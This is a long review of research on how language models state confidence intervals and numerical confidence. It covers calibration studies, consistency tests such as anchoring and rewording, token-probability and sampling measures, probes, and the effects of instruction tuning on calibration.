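The best coverage so far comes from forecasts of economics experiments. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of studies, most of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the effects. The models gave a 10th and a 90th percentile for each effect, which form an 80% interval. They had no search tool, and the findings appeared after their reported knowledge cutoffs, so they had to rely on judgement unless findings had leaked into their training data. Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures and excluded papers that had them, but could have missed some.

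The intervals from GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the reported effects. Those from the older GPT-5.1 contained 65.3%, the only result that differed from 80% by more than chance could explain. The test is fairly lenient because forecasts about the same paper are likely to be right or wrong together, and the 1,459 questions come from only 36 papers. The 862 questions that GPT-6 Astra answered come from 21.

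In Vivalt's study too, wider intervals generally went with larger errors. Vivalt expressed widths and errors in standard deviations of the outcome instead of dividing them by the true effect, which avoids the problem in QuantSightBench's comparison. The study is the strongest evidence so far that a model's judgement can produce intervals with good coverage and informative widths.

Having plenty of data doesn't guarantee that a model will give a good interval. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) simulates a food delivery company in New York and gives models access to its database of 235 tables. In one task, the model has records through April and must forecast a figure for May. Repeating April's $1.44 million would miss by $1.41 million, because the May figure depends on a minimum-pay rule that the model has to work out from the tables. An interval based on the figure's usual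 monthly variation would not account for the possibility that the model had overlooked the rule.

Intervals can also become wider without containing the true value more often. For *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro how a planned change would affect a machine-learning model's performance on 24 datasets. Its 80% intervals contained the result between 45.8% and 53.5% of the time, depending on the rest of the prompt. Adding a form for explaining why the change should work made the intervals 21% wider on average, but they contained the result 49.3% of the time with the form and 51.4% without it. More than half of the forms were blank, so much of the extra width cannot have come from new information. In a separate experiment on synthetic tasks, the average interval for a change in accuracy widened from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but the share of intervals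 containing the true value rose only from 59.2% to 61.3%.

A coverage figure applies only to a particular combination of model and question type. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value for 65–73% of news questions but only 42.6% of population statistics, even though the second test asked for a higher confidence level. The prompt may also affect coverage. Vivalt's may have helped by telling the models to allow for both uncertainty about the effect and sampling error.

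### People's intervals are also too narrow

Psychologists documented long before language models existed that people tend to give ranges that are too narrow, which they call overprecision. In the experiment by Yaniv and Foster described earlier, people's 95% intervals contained the truth 43% of the time, almost the same rate as Claude Opus 4.5's on population statistics. Like GPT-4o-mini's intervals, theirs barely changed with the confidence level requested.

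*Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) reports milder overconfidence in people, whose 80% intervals contained the outcome about 65% of the time. This figure is second-hand, attributed to earlier work by Moore and Healy, so it deserves less weight than Yaniv and Foster's own measurement. Taken at face value, it means that most of the models in Vivalt's study did better than people, GPT-5.1 did as well, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse. But the studies used different questions, and the two human figures show how much results can vary between studies.

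People asked to give confidence intervals usually have some idea of the answer but underestimate how far off they could be. A model whose 95% intervals contain the true value 43% of the time may be making the same mistake, so poor coverage doesn't prove that it invented the numbers.

### Why coverage alone is not enough

Intervals can be informative even when their coverage is poor. Suppose a model's errors follow a normal distribution on every question, and its 90% intervals are always half as wide as they should be. They will contain the truth only 59% of the time. But they will still be wider on harder questions, and doubling every width will bring coverage to exactly 90%.

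Intervals can also have good coverage but be uninformative. A model might estimate how much each of 100 treatments cuts deaths. Its errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points for the half that are well studied and 20 points for the obscure half. For every treatment, it gives its best guess plus or minus 26 points. These intervals contain the truth almost every time for the well-studied treatments and 81% of the time for the obscure ones, or about 90% of the time overall.

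The model gets that seemingly perfect average while using the same width for every interval. For a well-studied treatment that cuts deaths by about 23%, it would write "−3% to 49%", although the evidence supports an interval of about 20–26%. For an obscure treatment, the evidence supports a margin of plus or minus 33 points, so the model's margin of 26 is too narrow. The interval score, where lower is better, averages about 70 for the fixed width and 45 for intervals that match the evidence for each treatment.

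Ning and colleagues found a case where average coverage hid a large difference between questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 80% intervals contained the result about half the time overall, but only 24% to 31% of the time when performance changed noticeably, by at least 0.01 on the study's scale.

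## Whether the numbers change when the question changes

A user could detect the fixed 26-point margin in the example above by asking about a well-studied treatment and an obscure one, since the model would give the same margin for both.

An interval that expresses real uncertainty should widen when the user asks for a higher confidence level, poses a harder question or supplies less evidence. It should stay the same when the user only rewords the question or mentions an unrelated number. Most of these properties can be tested without knowing the true value, so the tests also work for quantities nobody has measured. Passing them doesn't show that the intervals are wide enough.

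### Guessing an age at death

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test in which the exact difficulty of each question is known. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. This task is closely related to stating a confidence interval. A guess of 78 with a margin of 5 years gives the interval 73–83, but the model supplies the confidence level instead of the bounds.

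US life tables give the true probability for a guess g and a margin r:

P = Σ S_i · q_i, for every age i from g − r to g + r,

where S_i is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q_i is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. Even the best guess has a limited chance of success, and Michael and colleagues define difficulty as one minus that chance. They then calculate how steeply overconfidence, which is the stated confidence minus the true probability, rises with difficulty.

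Suppose a model always makes the best guess and always states 80% confidence. If the best guess succeeds 90% of the time on one question, the difficulty is 0.1 and the model's overconfidence is −0.1. If it succeeds 10% of the time on another, the difficulty is 0.9 and the overconfidence is 0.7. Both rise by 0.8, so the slope of overconfidence against difficulty is 1. A model that stated 90% on the first question and 10% on the second would have no overconfidence on either, and its slope would be 0. A slope of 1 means that the stated number doesn't depend on difficulty, either because it is constant or because it varies for unrelated reasons.

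| Model | Type | Average stated confidence | Average true probability | Slope | Share of answers in multiples of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 48.4% | 0.941 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.874 | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 53.3% | 0.782 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 | 100% |
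| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 53.8% | 0.192 | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.327 | 98.8% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.189 | 69.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 54.5% | 0.180 | 90.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.092 | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 | 29.0% |

The chat models had an average slope of 0.73 and the reasoning models 0.17, though the two types overlap, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower slope than Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its stated confidence barely depended on how hard the question was, although its guesses were fine. Ten of the eleven models had an average true probability between 53% and 55%, close to the maximum of 56.8%, so they differed far more in their stated confidence than in the ages they guessed.

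With a margin of 1 year, the hardest setting, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points between the two settings, but the stated confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect, and Michael and colleagues attribute it largely to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. The pattern also appears in their other tests. Claude Sonnet 4 got 45% of a set of logic problems right and 99% of a set of reading questions, but its average confidence rose only from 71% to 83%.

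Chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers, and reasoning models did so in 61.1%. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a figure by at most 2.5 points, so a round number isn't necessarily made up. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded nine answers out of ten and still had a slope of only 0.18.

### Estimation without self-knowledge

A reasoning model could do well on LifeEval by remembering the life tables and doing the same calculation as the experimenters. The result would be a genuine estimate of how long Americans live, but the model could produce it without assessing its own knowledge.

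To check for this, Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning each model wrote before answering. It found strong evidence of specific table values in more than 70% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models with the lowest slopes. It found such evidence in half of o3's answers and in almost none from GPT-4o or the Claude models.

Memory of the tables probably isn't the whole explanation. Among answers with no sign of table values, the slope was 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4, far below the chat models' average of 0.73. The other three reasoning models had at most 45 such answers each, which is too few to say much. The check can also miss cases where a model uses a remembered table without quoting it.

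A model needs only general knowledge, not a life table, to work out that a guess at someone's lifespan is unlikely to be right to within a year. Even someone who has memorized the tables can't be sure how long a particular person will live. With an obscure drug trial, much of the uncertainty comes from how little the model remembers about the trial, and LifeEval doesn't vary how much the model remembers.

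### Asking for a higher level

In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) asked two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, for confidence intervals on almost 7,000 questions with numerical answers, taken from financial reports, medical exams and the general-knowledge test MMLU. They specified a confidence level of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% in each prompt and told the models to widen the interval when they were less sure.

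If a belief follows a normal distribution, its 95% interval is about 2.3 times as wide as its 60% interval, so it should contain the answer much more often. But GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answers to the medical questions 60.3% of the time at the 95% confidence level and 60.4% at the 60% level. The correlation between confidence level and interval length ranged from −0.01 to 0.02 across all combinations of model, question set and prompt style.

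Bahaj and colleagues suggest that the models either don't understand the concept of confidence or can't adjust their confidence when instructed to. They favour the second explanation because the intervals varied with the type of question. Relative to the size of the numbers, the intervals were widest for the financial questions, which the models got wrong most often, and narrowest for MMLU. This is some evidence that width tracks difficulty, although the three sets also differ in the kinds of numbers they contain. It doesn't show that the models understood what "95%" meant, since a person who has never heard of confidence levels can still give a wider range when unsure.

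The near-zero correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the answers differed enormously in size, up to 81 billion in the financial set. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions at the 60% level, with intervals 2 units wide for 999 of them and 2 billion units wide for the last. If it doubles every width at the 95% level, the correlation between level and width is still only about 0.01, because the one huge interval accounts for nearly all the variation in width. The flat hit rates don't have this problem, and they resemble the flat curve that Epstein and colleagues found for Fermi questions. The larger models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested did widen their intervals at higher levels, but not by enough.

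### Do the intervals fit inside each other?

A 95% interval should contain the 80% interval for the same question, not just be wider. Suppose a model gives an 80% interval of 12–28% and, in another session, a 95% interval of 14–31%. If each interval leaves equal chances on both sides, the model has assigned a 10% chance to values below 12% but only a 2.5% chance to values below 14%. Both can't be right, because every value below 12% is also below 14%. *JevBench* (2026), a test of logical consistency, states the general rule that if one claim implies another, the implied claim must be at least as probable.

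In Qin and Andriushchenko's results, the average interval widens as the confidence level rises, but this doesn't guarantee that each individual interval does. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which tested probabilities instead of intervals, found that systems can differ greatly in how closely they follow the rules of probability, even when they start from similar probabilities. In such cases, a specialised decision model called Jev deviated from the rules by 0.028 on average, compared with 0.257 for the general-purpose model Qwen3.8-27B.

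### Whose answer is it?

A model may also state a different confidence in the same answer depending on who seems to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, using stated confidence, not intervals. For multiple-choice questions from MMLU, they presented each of the four options separately, either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

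Six open models gave confidence percentages that were, on average, 18.1 points higher when the answer was presented as their own than when it was not. This gap ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 for the larger Qwen3 model. The average gap was 26.8 points when the models chose from phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the experimenters converted to numbers. It was 15.8 points when the experimenters instead read the probability of the word "true" from the models' output. GPT-5.2's gap was 8 to 22 points, depending on the method.

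A model could reasonably be somewhat more confident in an option presented as its own answer than in one suggested by the user, because it normally gives the answer it finds most likely. But only one of the four options can be correct, so its confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total ranged from 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

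The models were better calibrated when the answer came from the user, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving a model's answer into the user's message before asking how confident it is. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because one prompt asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

### Rewording the request

Small changes of wording seem to matter less. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two equivalent requests for a confidence score on 100 questions. For both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, the scores under the two wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. This suggests that the ranking of the questions is fairly stable, but the correlation doesn't measure whether one wording raised the scores overall, because adding 20 points to every score would leave it unchanged.

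How much stated confidence changes may also depend on which part of the prompt is reworded. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence had an average robustness score of 0.986 when the experimenters reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for the confidence. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less stable.

A test of rewording needs a baseline, because a model's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports an average standard deviation of 0.097 in stated probabilities when the same prompt was repeated. Telling the models that squared error would determine their score changed the probabilities by 0.123 (the root mean square difference). Two single answers with a standard deviation of 0.097 would differ by about 0.137 by chance, so the overall change may be only noise.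 For Llama the change was 0.218, which chance can't easily explain.

Users may also switch between numbers and words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested whether 19 models could turn a probability into a phrase and then recover the probability from the phrase. Four of them, including GPT-5.4 nano, did no better than giving the same probability every time, which would miss by 25 percentage points on average.

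### Unrelated numbers

People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an arbitrary one, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) applies the standard test to models. The experimenter asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then asks the model to estimate the number.

Following an anchor is a mistake only if the number carries no information. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) separates the two cases by describing the same numbers either as the output of a random-number generator or as coming from a reliable reference source. It measures the pull of the anchors as

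index = (ln high estimate − ln low estimate) / (ln high anchor − ln low anchor),

where the high estimate is the one the model gives after seeing the high anchor. If a model estimates that a treatment cuts deaths by 20% after seeing a random 10, and by 26% after seeing a random 40, the index is 0.19. It should be zero for random numbers and higher for a reliable source.

Bahaj and colleagues ran a related test on intervals by adding a hint to the question that contained a random interval generated around the correct answer. On the financial questions, the share of GPT-4o-mini's intervals that contained the answer rose from 18% to between 45% and 50%, so the hints must have moved the bounds a long way. The hint's supposed source made little difference. The share rose to 45% when the hint came from "the textbook" and to 47% when the user could only "vaguely remember" it.

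A model's uncertainty may affect how far an anchor, such as a random number, moves its estimate. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist anchors when they were confidently wrong but remained susceptible when they were right with low confidence. If this holds generally, the size of the shift is a rough measure of the model's unstated uncertainty. If a random number moves a model's estimate from 20% to 26%, the model shouldn't give an interval of 22–24%.

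A test with a single anchor is weak evidence, however. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes 2,430 versions of one anchoring test to show how researchers' choices can lead to different conclusions. The versions differ in the model, the distance of the anchor, how the prompt presents it and how outliers are handled.

### Testing one interval from a chat window

A user can combine these tests without access to the model's weights. Suppose the user describes the hypothetical trial from earlier, in which 500 of 5,000 treated patients and 650 of 5,000 untreated patients died. The user asks how much the treatment reduces deaths, with a 95% interval that covers only sampling error. The model should not have access to Python, because with it the test would mainly show whether the model's code works. Each question needs a fresh session, because a model that can see its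 earlier interval can make the next one consistent with it.

The right-hand column contains invented answers from an imaginary model that fails most of the tests. Each is the typical answer over several sessions.

| Request | Correct by the usual formula | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 14–31% | 14–31%, with bounds varying by up to 2 points |
| 80% interval | 17–28% | 14–31% |
| 99% interval | 11–33% | 14–31% |
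| 95% interval, with a tenth of the patients and deaths | −9% to 46% | 12–33% |
| 95% interval, as a risk ratio | 0.69–0.86 | 0.60–0.95 |
| 95% interval, after an unrelated mention of the number 60 | 14–31% | 21–40% |
| Values with a 2.5% chance of being too high and too low, in separate sessions | 14% and 31% | 6% and 43% |

1. Repeat the original question in about ten sessions. This shows how much the bounds vary by chance, so in the example a later shift of 2 points means nothing. If the central estimate jumped between 10% and 40%, an interval of 14–31% would understate how much the model's answers vary. Identical answers are harder to interpret, because the model could be calculating, remembering a figure or repeating a habitual one.

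2. Change the level. The imaginary model gives 14–31% at 80%, 95% and 99%, and at most one of those labels can be right. The user should then disregard the percentage and treat the answer as a range with no stated level. There is an innocent explanation if the model took the interval from a published paper, which may report only a 95% interval. In that case the model should say so, and the user can check the paper.

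3. Change the evidence. With 500 patients in each group and the same death rates, the interval should include the possibility that the treatment does nothing or even causes deaths. An answer of 12–33% would suggest a clear benefit that the data don't establish, and it would show that the model makes little use of the sample size. Passing this test shows only that the model can take account of a sample size, not that it can judge its own knowledge. If the original interval came from memory, with no data in the prompt, the user can ask about a less studied drug or one with a made-up name. A similar interval for the made-up drug would be strong evidence that the model is filling in a format.

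4. Reword the question. A risk ratio of 0.60–0.95 is a reduction of 5–40%, so the imaginary model has given a much wider interval for the same quantity after a change of units. The unrelated 60 also pulled both bounds upwards. Shifts larger than the variation in the first step mean that the bounds depend partly on the prompt. The user can also present the interval as a colleague's estimate and ask how likely it is to contain the true value. An answer far from 95% would contradict the original label.

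5. Ask for the two bounds separately. One session asks for a value that the true reduction has a 2.5% chance of falling below, and another for a value that it has a 2.5% chance of exceeding. The imaginary model answers 6% and 43%, which makes a second 95% interval that contradicts the first. Before concluding that the model has no settled estimate, the user should check that both questions mean the same thing, because the wider bounds might include doubts about how well the researchers ran the trial. *OpenEstimate* (2025), which compares several ways of asking for uncertainty, guards against another misunderstanding. Its prompt tells the model to describe its uncertainty about the single true value for the population, not the spread of outcomes across individuals. If the two intervals still disagree after such a clarification, the wider one is usually safer to plan with, because most models'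 stated intervals are too narrow.

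## Whether stated intervals match the model's own answer distribution

A model might give an interval of 14–31% when asked for both bounds together, but 6–43% for the same quantity when asked for each bound separately. To compare these intervals with the model's answer distribution, the probabilities of its possible answers, an experimenter needs to measure that distribution without asking the model how uncertain it is.

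### One interval against a hundred answers

Suppose an experimenter asks a model the same numerical question 100 times in separate sessions. Excluding the five lowest and five highest, the answers range from 40 to 90, which is the central 90% range of the answer distribution. When asked for a 90% interval, the model gives 60–70, which contains only 25 of the 100 answers.

An interval that held 90% of the distribution would contain about 90 of the answers, and chance alone would rarely take the count below 84. The stated interval is therefore unfaithful, whatever the true value is. Even if the true value is 65, which the interval contains, the interval is far too narrow for the spread of the model's answers. A stated interval of 40–90 would have been faithful even if the true value were 120, which lies outside it.

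Comparing widths is not enough to tell whether a stated interval matches the model's answer distribution. An interval of 100–150 is as wide as one of 40–90, but it can contain at most five of the sampled answers.

Stated confidence can fail in a similar way. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) describes a pattern from earlier work in which a model gives one answer with 100% confidence and then, when sampled again, a different answer with 95% confidence.

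### Four ways to measure uncertainty without asking

The most direct method reads the token probabilities. To get the probability of a complete number, the experimenter multiplies the probabilities of its parts, as Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, explain. For 23.5, this gives

P(23.5) = P(2) · P(3 | 2) · P(. | 23) · P(5 | 23.),

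where each factor is the probability of the next token given the ones before it. Doing this for many candidate numbers builds up the distribution. It requires a provider that returns token probabilities, or a model that the experimenter can run.

Long answers have tiny probabilities because they contain many tokens, so researchers often average instead. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, use

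uncertainty = 1 − exp( (1/n) · Σ log p_i ),

where p_i is the probability of token i and n is the number of tokens. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, this gives an uncertainty of 0.4, although the model would write that exact answer only 22% of the time.

Repeated sampling needs only the model's text, so it works with any chatbot, but the cost grows with the number of samples.

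Answers in words need an extra step, since "Cambridge" and "Cambridge, UK" are the same answer. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning, usually with the help of another model, and then computes

H = −Σ q_c · log₂ q_c,

where q_c is the share of answers in group c. Podolak and Verma give an example in which a model names Charles Babbage's birthplace as Cambridge five times and London twice, for an entropy of 0.86 bits. If all the answers agree, the entropy is zero. With five samples it can reach at most 2.32 bits, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) points out. Entropy is a poor guide to the width of an interval, however, because it ignores distance. Answers split evenly between 22% and 23% have the same entropy as answers split evenly between 5% and 60%.

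The last method trains a small model, called a probe, to predict some property of the answer from the network's hidden states, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. This requires access to the hidden states and a set of training examples. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the network for each question.

### Predicting the spread before the model writes a digit

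Piskorz and colleagues used probes to test whether a network holds information about the spread of its answers before it writes any of them. They gave Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, series of numbers as text and sampled its next number 100 times for each series. They also saved the hidden states from the last eight layers just before the first digit of the answer.

They trained the probes to predict the mean, the median and other percentiles of the 100 samples from those hidden states alone. Because the numbers varied so much in size, each probe predicts an order of magnitude and a value at that scale. For the percentiles, Piskorz and colleagues used the pinball loss,

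loss = max( τ · (y − q), (1 − τ) · (q − y) ),

where y is a sampled answer, q is the predicted percentile and τ is its level. For the 95th percentile, each unit by which a sample lies above q costs 0.95, and each unit by which it lies below costs 0.05. The average loss is lowest when 5% of the samples lie above q. The interval score works on the same principle, except that it uses the true value where the probe's training uses the model's own answers.

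On artificial series such as noisy waves, the probes' 90% intervals contained 90.5–91.3% of the model's samples, and their 50% intervals contained 48–53%. The predicted spread also rose and fell with the actual spread across series. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B. For Phi-3.5-mini, the 90% intervals contained slightly fewer of the model's samples, 87–89%.

The probe was much less accurate on the outer bounds for individual series. In the set with values between −1 and 1, it missed the median of the samples by 0.05 on average, but the 5th and 95th percentiles by 0.40 each. Some of that error arises because 100 samples give only a rough estimate of the extreme percentiles the probe was predicting.

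The probes were also less accurate on unfamiliar data. Piskorz and colleagues trained a probe on real series from 31 datasets, including births and airline passengers, and its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the samples. When they tested probes on datasets left out of training, the intervals contained 82.1%. A probe trained only on artificial series produced intervals that contained 67.7% of the samples for real series.

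These results may not extend to factual questions, which the experiments did not include. In a number series, all the evidence is in the prompt, and a probe could succeed largely by detecting how noisy the series is. When a model estimates how much a treatment reduces deaths, its uncertainty depends mostly on what it learned in training. However, Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy, so hidden states can also contain information about how much a model's written answers vary in meaning.

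The experiments did not include stated intervals either. They show that a network can hold an estimate of its own spread, but a model could still write bounds that don't depend on that estimate. Testing whether they do requires changing the estimate inside the network.

### Stated confidence against the other measures

The large comparisons test stated confidence rather than stated intervals. Epstein and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and found that intervals built from its token probabilities contained the true value far more often than the intervals it wrote. This is indirect evidence that the two kinds of interval don't match, since matching intervals would have contained the true value equally often.

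*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the probability the model gave to the chosen option.

On individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. It rose to 0.48 when Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores for each combination of model, task and prompt, largely because instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow requests) scored higher than base models on both measures. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was −0.005.

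Stated confidence and answer probability can be close in value and still have a low correlation. This can happen when a model rates nearly every answer 9 or 10 and gives nearly every chosen option a probability close to 1, because neither number varies much. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel", because the differences between states of uncertainty are lost when a model writes "9" for many of them.

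Averaging the numbers a model could have stated, weighted by their probabilities, can recover some of this detail. If a model writes "9" with probability 0.6 and "7" with probability 0.4, the weighted average is 8.2. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that this weighting made stated confidence better at identifying which answers to discard.

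Stated confidence tracked variation in the model's answers better on trivia questions without fixed options. Zhang and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and compared the average stated confidence with semantic entropy, a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning. For ten instruction-tuned models, the correlation between higher confidence and lower entropy ranged from 0.15 to 0.59, averaging about 0.40. The corresponding base models averaged about 0.19. On questions about a passage of text, though, no model exceeded 0.25. Stated confidence therefore partly reflects how much a model's factual answers vary, and instruction tuning seems to have made the link stronger.

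In three models, adding praise, criticism or an irrelevant remark to the prompt raised the average stated confidence but lowered its correlation with token probabilities from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. Telling the models that their stated confidence should reflect their token probabilities had no significant effect.

Two larger studies compared each measure with the correct answers, so they test calibration rather than faithfulness. Tao and colleagues tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They compared averaged token probabilities, numerical confidence and hedging words such as "probably", which another model converted to a score. The hedging words had the lowest calibration error and best separated right answers from wrong ones. Part of their advantage in small models was an artefact, because the scoring model gave high uncertainty to answers that didn't follow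 the instructions, many of which were wrong.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, analysed 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from open models. They drew ten answers per prompt and used the frequency of each answer as its confidence, which was the best calibrated of their four measures. In instruction-tuned models, stated confidence had no meaningful relationship with accuracy, and in reasoning models it was only slightly better. The two studies don't conflict over which measure is best, because Tao and colleagues didn't test repeated sampling and Müller and colleagues didn't test hedging words.

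Sampling may also do well partly because it uses more computation. Podolak and Verma gave 270 questions to DeepSeek-R1-32B. When the model answered without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance. Semantic entropy from ten samples reached 0.88 but used about 14 times as many tokens. When the model reasoned for about 200 tokens first, its stated confidence reached 0.72 overall. On factual questions it reached 0.84, close to the 0.89 for semantic entropy.

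A second model given only the first model's reasoning could closely reconstruct its confidence scores. Podolak and Verma conclude that the first model had no hidden estimate of its uncertainty, and that its stated confidence summarised the alternatives it had written down. The reconstruction supports the claim about summarising more strongly, because a model could hold an estimate in its hidden states, as in the number-series experiments, without using it when it states a confidence.

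### Does preference training spoil the token probabilities?

Matching the model's answer distribution may not improve a stated interval if training has distorted that distribution. According to Müller and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) started much of this debate. It used the probabilities of the answer letters on a multiple-choice exam as confidence scores. These scores were well calibrated for the base model and much worse calibrated after further training. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True), a method that asks a model whether its answer is true and measures the probability of "True". Later papers also cite them for the finding that training after the base stage changes a model's confidence.

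*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) repeats the comparison with three pairs of open models. The table shows the change from the base model to the instruction-tuned model in each pair. Figures are percentages, and ECE is expected calibration error.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of token probabilities | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
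| Qwen2.5-7B | School science | 80.6 → 81.6 | 49.6 → 60.4 | 6.9 → 11.3 | 35.3 → 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Common sense | 85.2 → 82.5 | 27.4 → 39.0 | 1.6 → 12.7 | 59.1 → 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B | School science | 80.1 → 83.4 | 76.6 → 93.8 | 8.4 → 10.2 | 10.8 → 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 84.9 → 91.5 | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
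| Mistral-7B | Common sense | 57.4 → 69.2 | 47.9 → 92.2 | 5.1 → 15.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | School science | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 8.0 → 8.5 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Common sense | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 7.7 → 11.5 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

Token probabilities became less well calibrated in all nine comparisons, while stated confidence became better calibrated in six. The two can change largely independently. On school science questions, for example, Llama's stated confidence rose by 41 points, but its accuracy did not change and the spread of probability over the answer options barely changed.

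Müller and colleagues found the same kind of damage, to varying degrees, in many instruction-tuned models, which often put nearly all the probability on one option. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral tended to commit to one option, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several and were better calibrated.

Tao and colleagues found the opposite effect of training in Qwen3, where the further-trained models were better calibrated than the base models on all three measures, including token probabilities. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in method. Tao and colleagues averaged over every token of a response that included brief reasoning, whereas the other studies read only the probabilities of the answer options. Differences in training recipes between model generations may also contribute.

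None of these comparisons isolates preference training, because instruction-tuned models have usually gone through supervised fine-tuning as well, and either stage could have changed the probabilities. The evidence supports only the claim that training after the base stage often makes the probabilities of answer options overconfident.

Confidence estimated by sampling answers can also be miscalibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models were well calibrated when sampled answers were grouped by meaning. Müller and colleagues report that, in the same study, instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning both broke this calibration. Their own result is more favourable, since answer frequency was the best of the four measures they compared, but it could still be inaccurate on some tasks.

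### What a mismatch can show

A model's answers may vary widely because the question is ambiguous, not because the model is uncertain about the fact. In the trial described earlier, deaths fell from 13% to 10%, which is a relative reduction of 23% or an absolute reduction of 3 percentage points. If half of the model's answers are 23% and half are 3%, the distribution is wide even though the model may have little uncertainty about either figure. A stated interval of 14–31% would then seem not to match the distribution until the experimenter specified which reduction the question was about.

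Token probabilities also depend on the type of token. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found that, in all five models tested, digits and symbols had higher average certainty than words that carry meaning. In "14–31%", the model could be almost certain of the dash and the percent sign, which would raise the average even if it doubted the bounds.

Rescaling the answer options' probabilities to add up to 100% can also hide uncertainty. If a model gives option A a probability of 3% and the other options 1% in total, A's rescaled probability is 75%, even though 96% of the original probability was on replies that weren't among the options. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tracks this remainder as "unexpressed mass". Kim and Kang (2026), in *Asking Is Not Enough*, argue more generally that both token-based and stated confidence depend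 on how the experimenter measures them.

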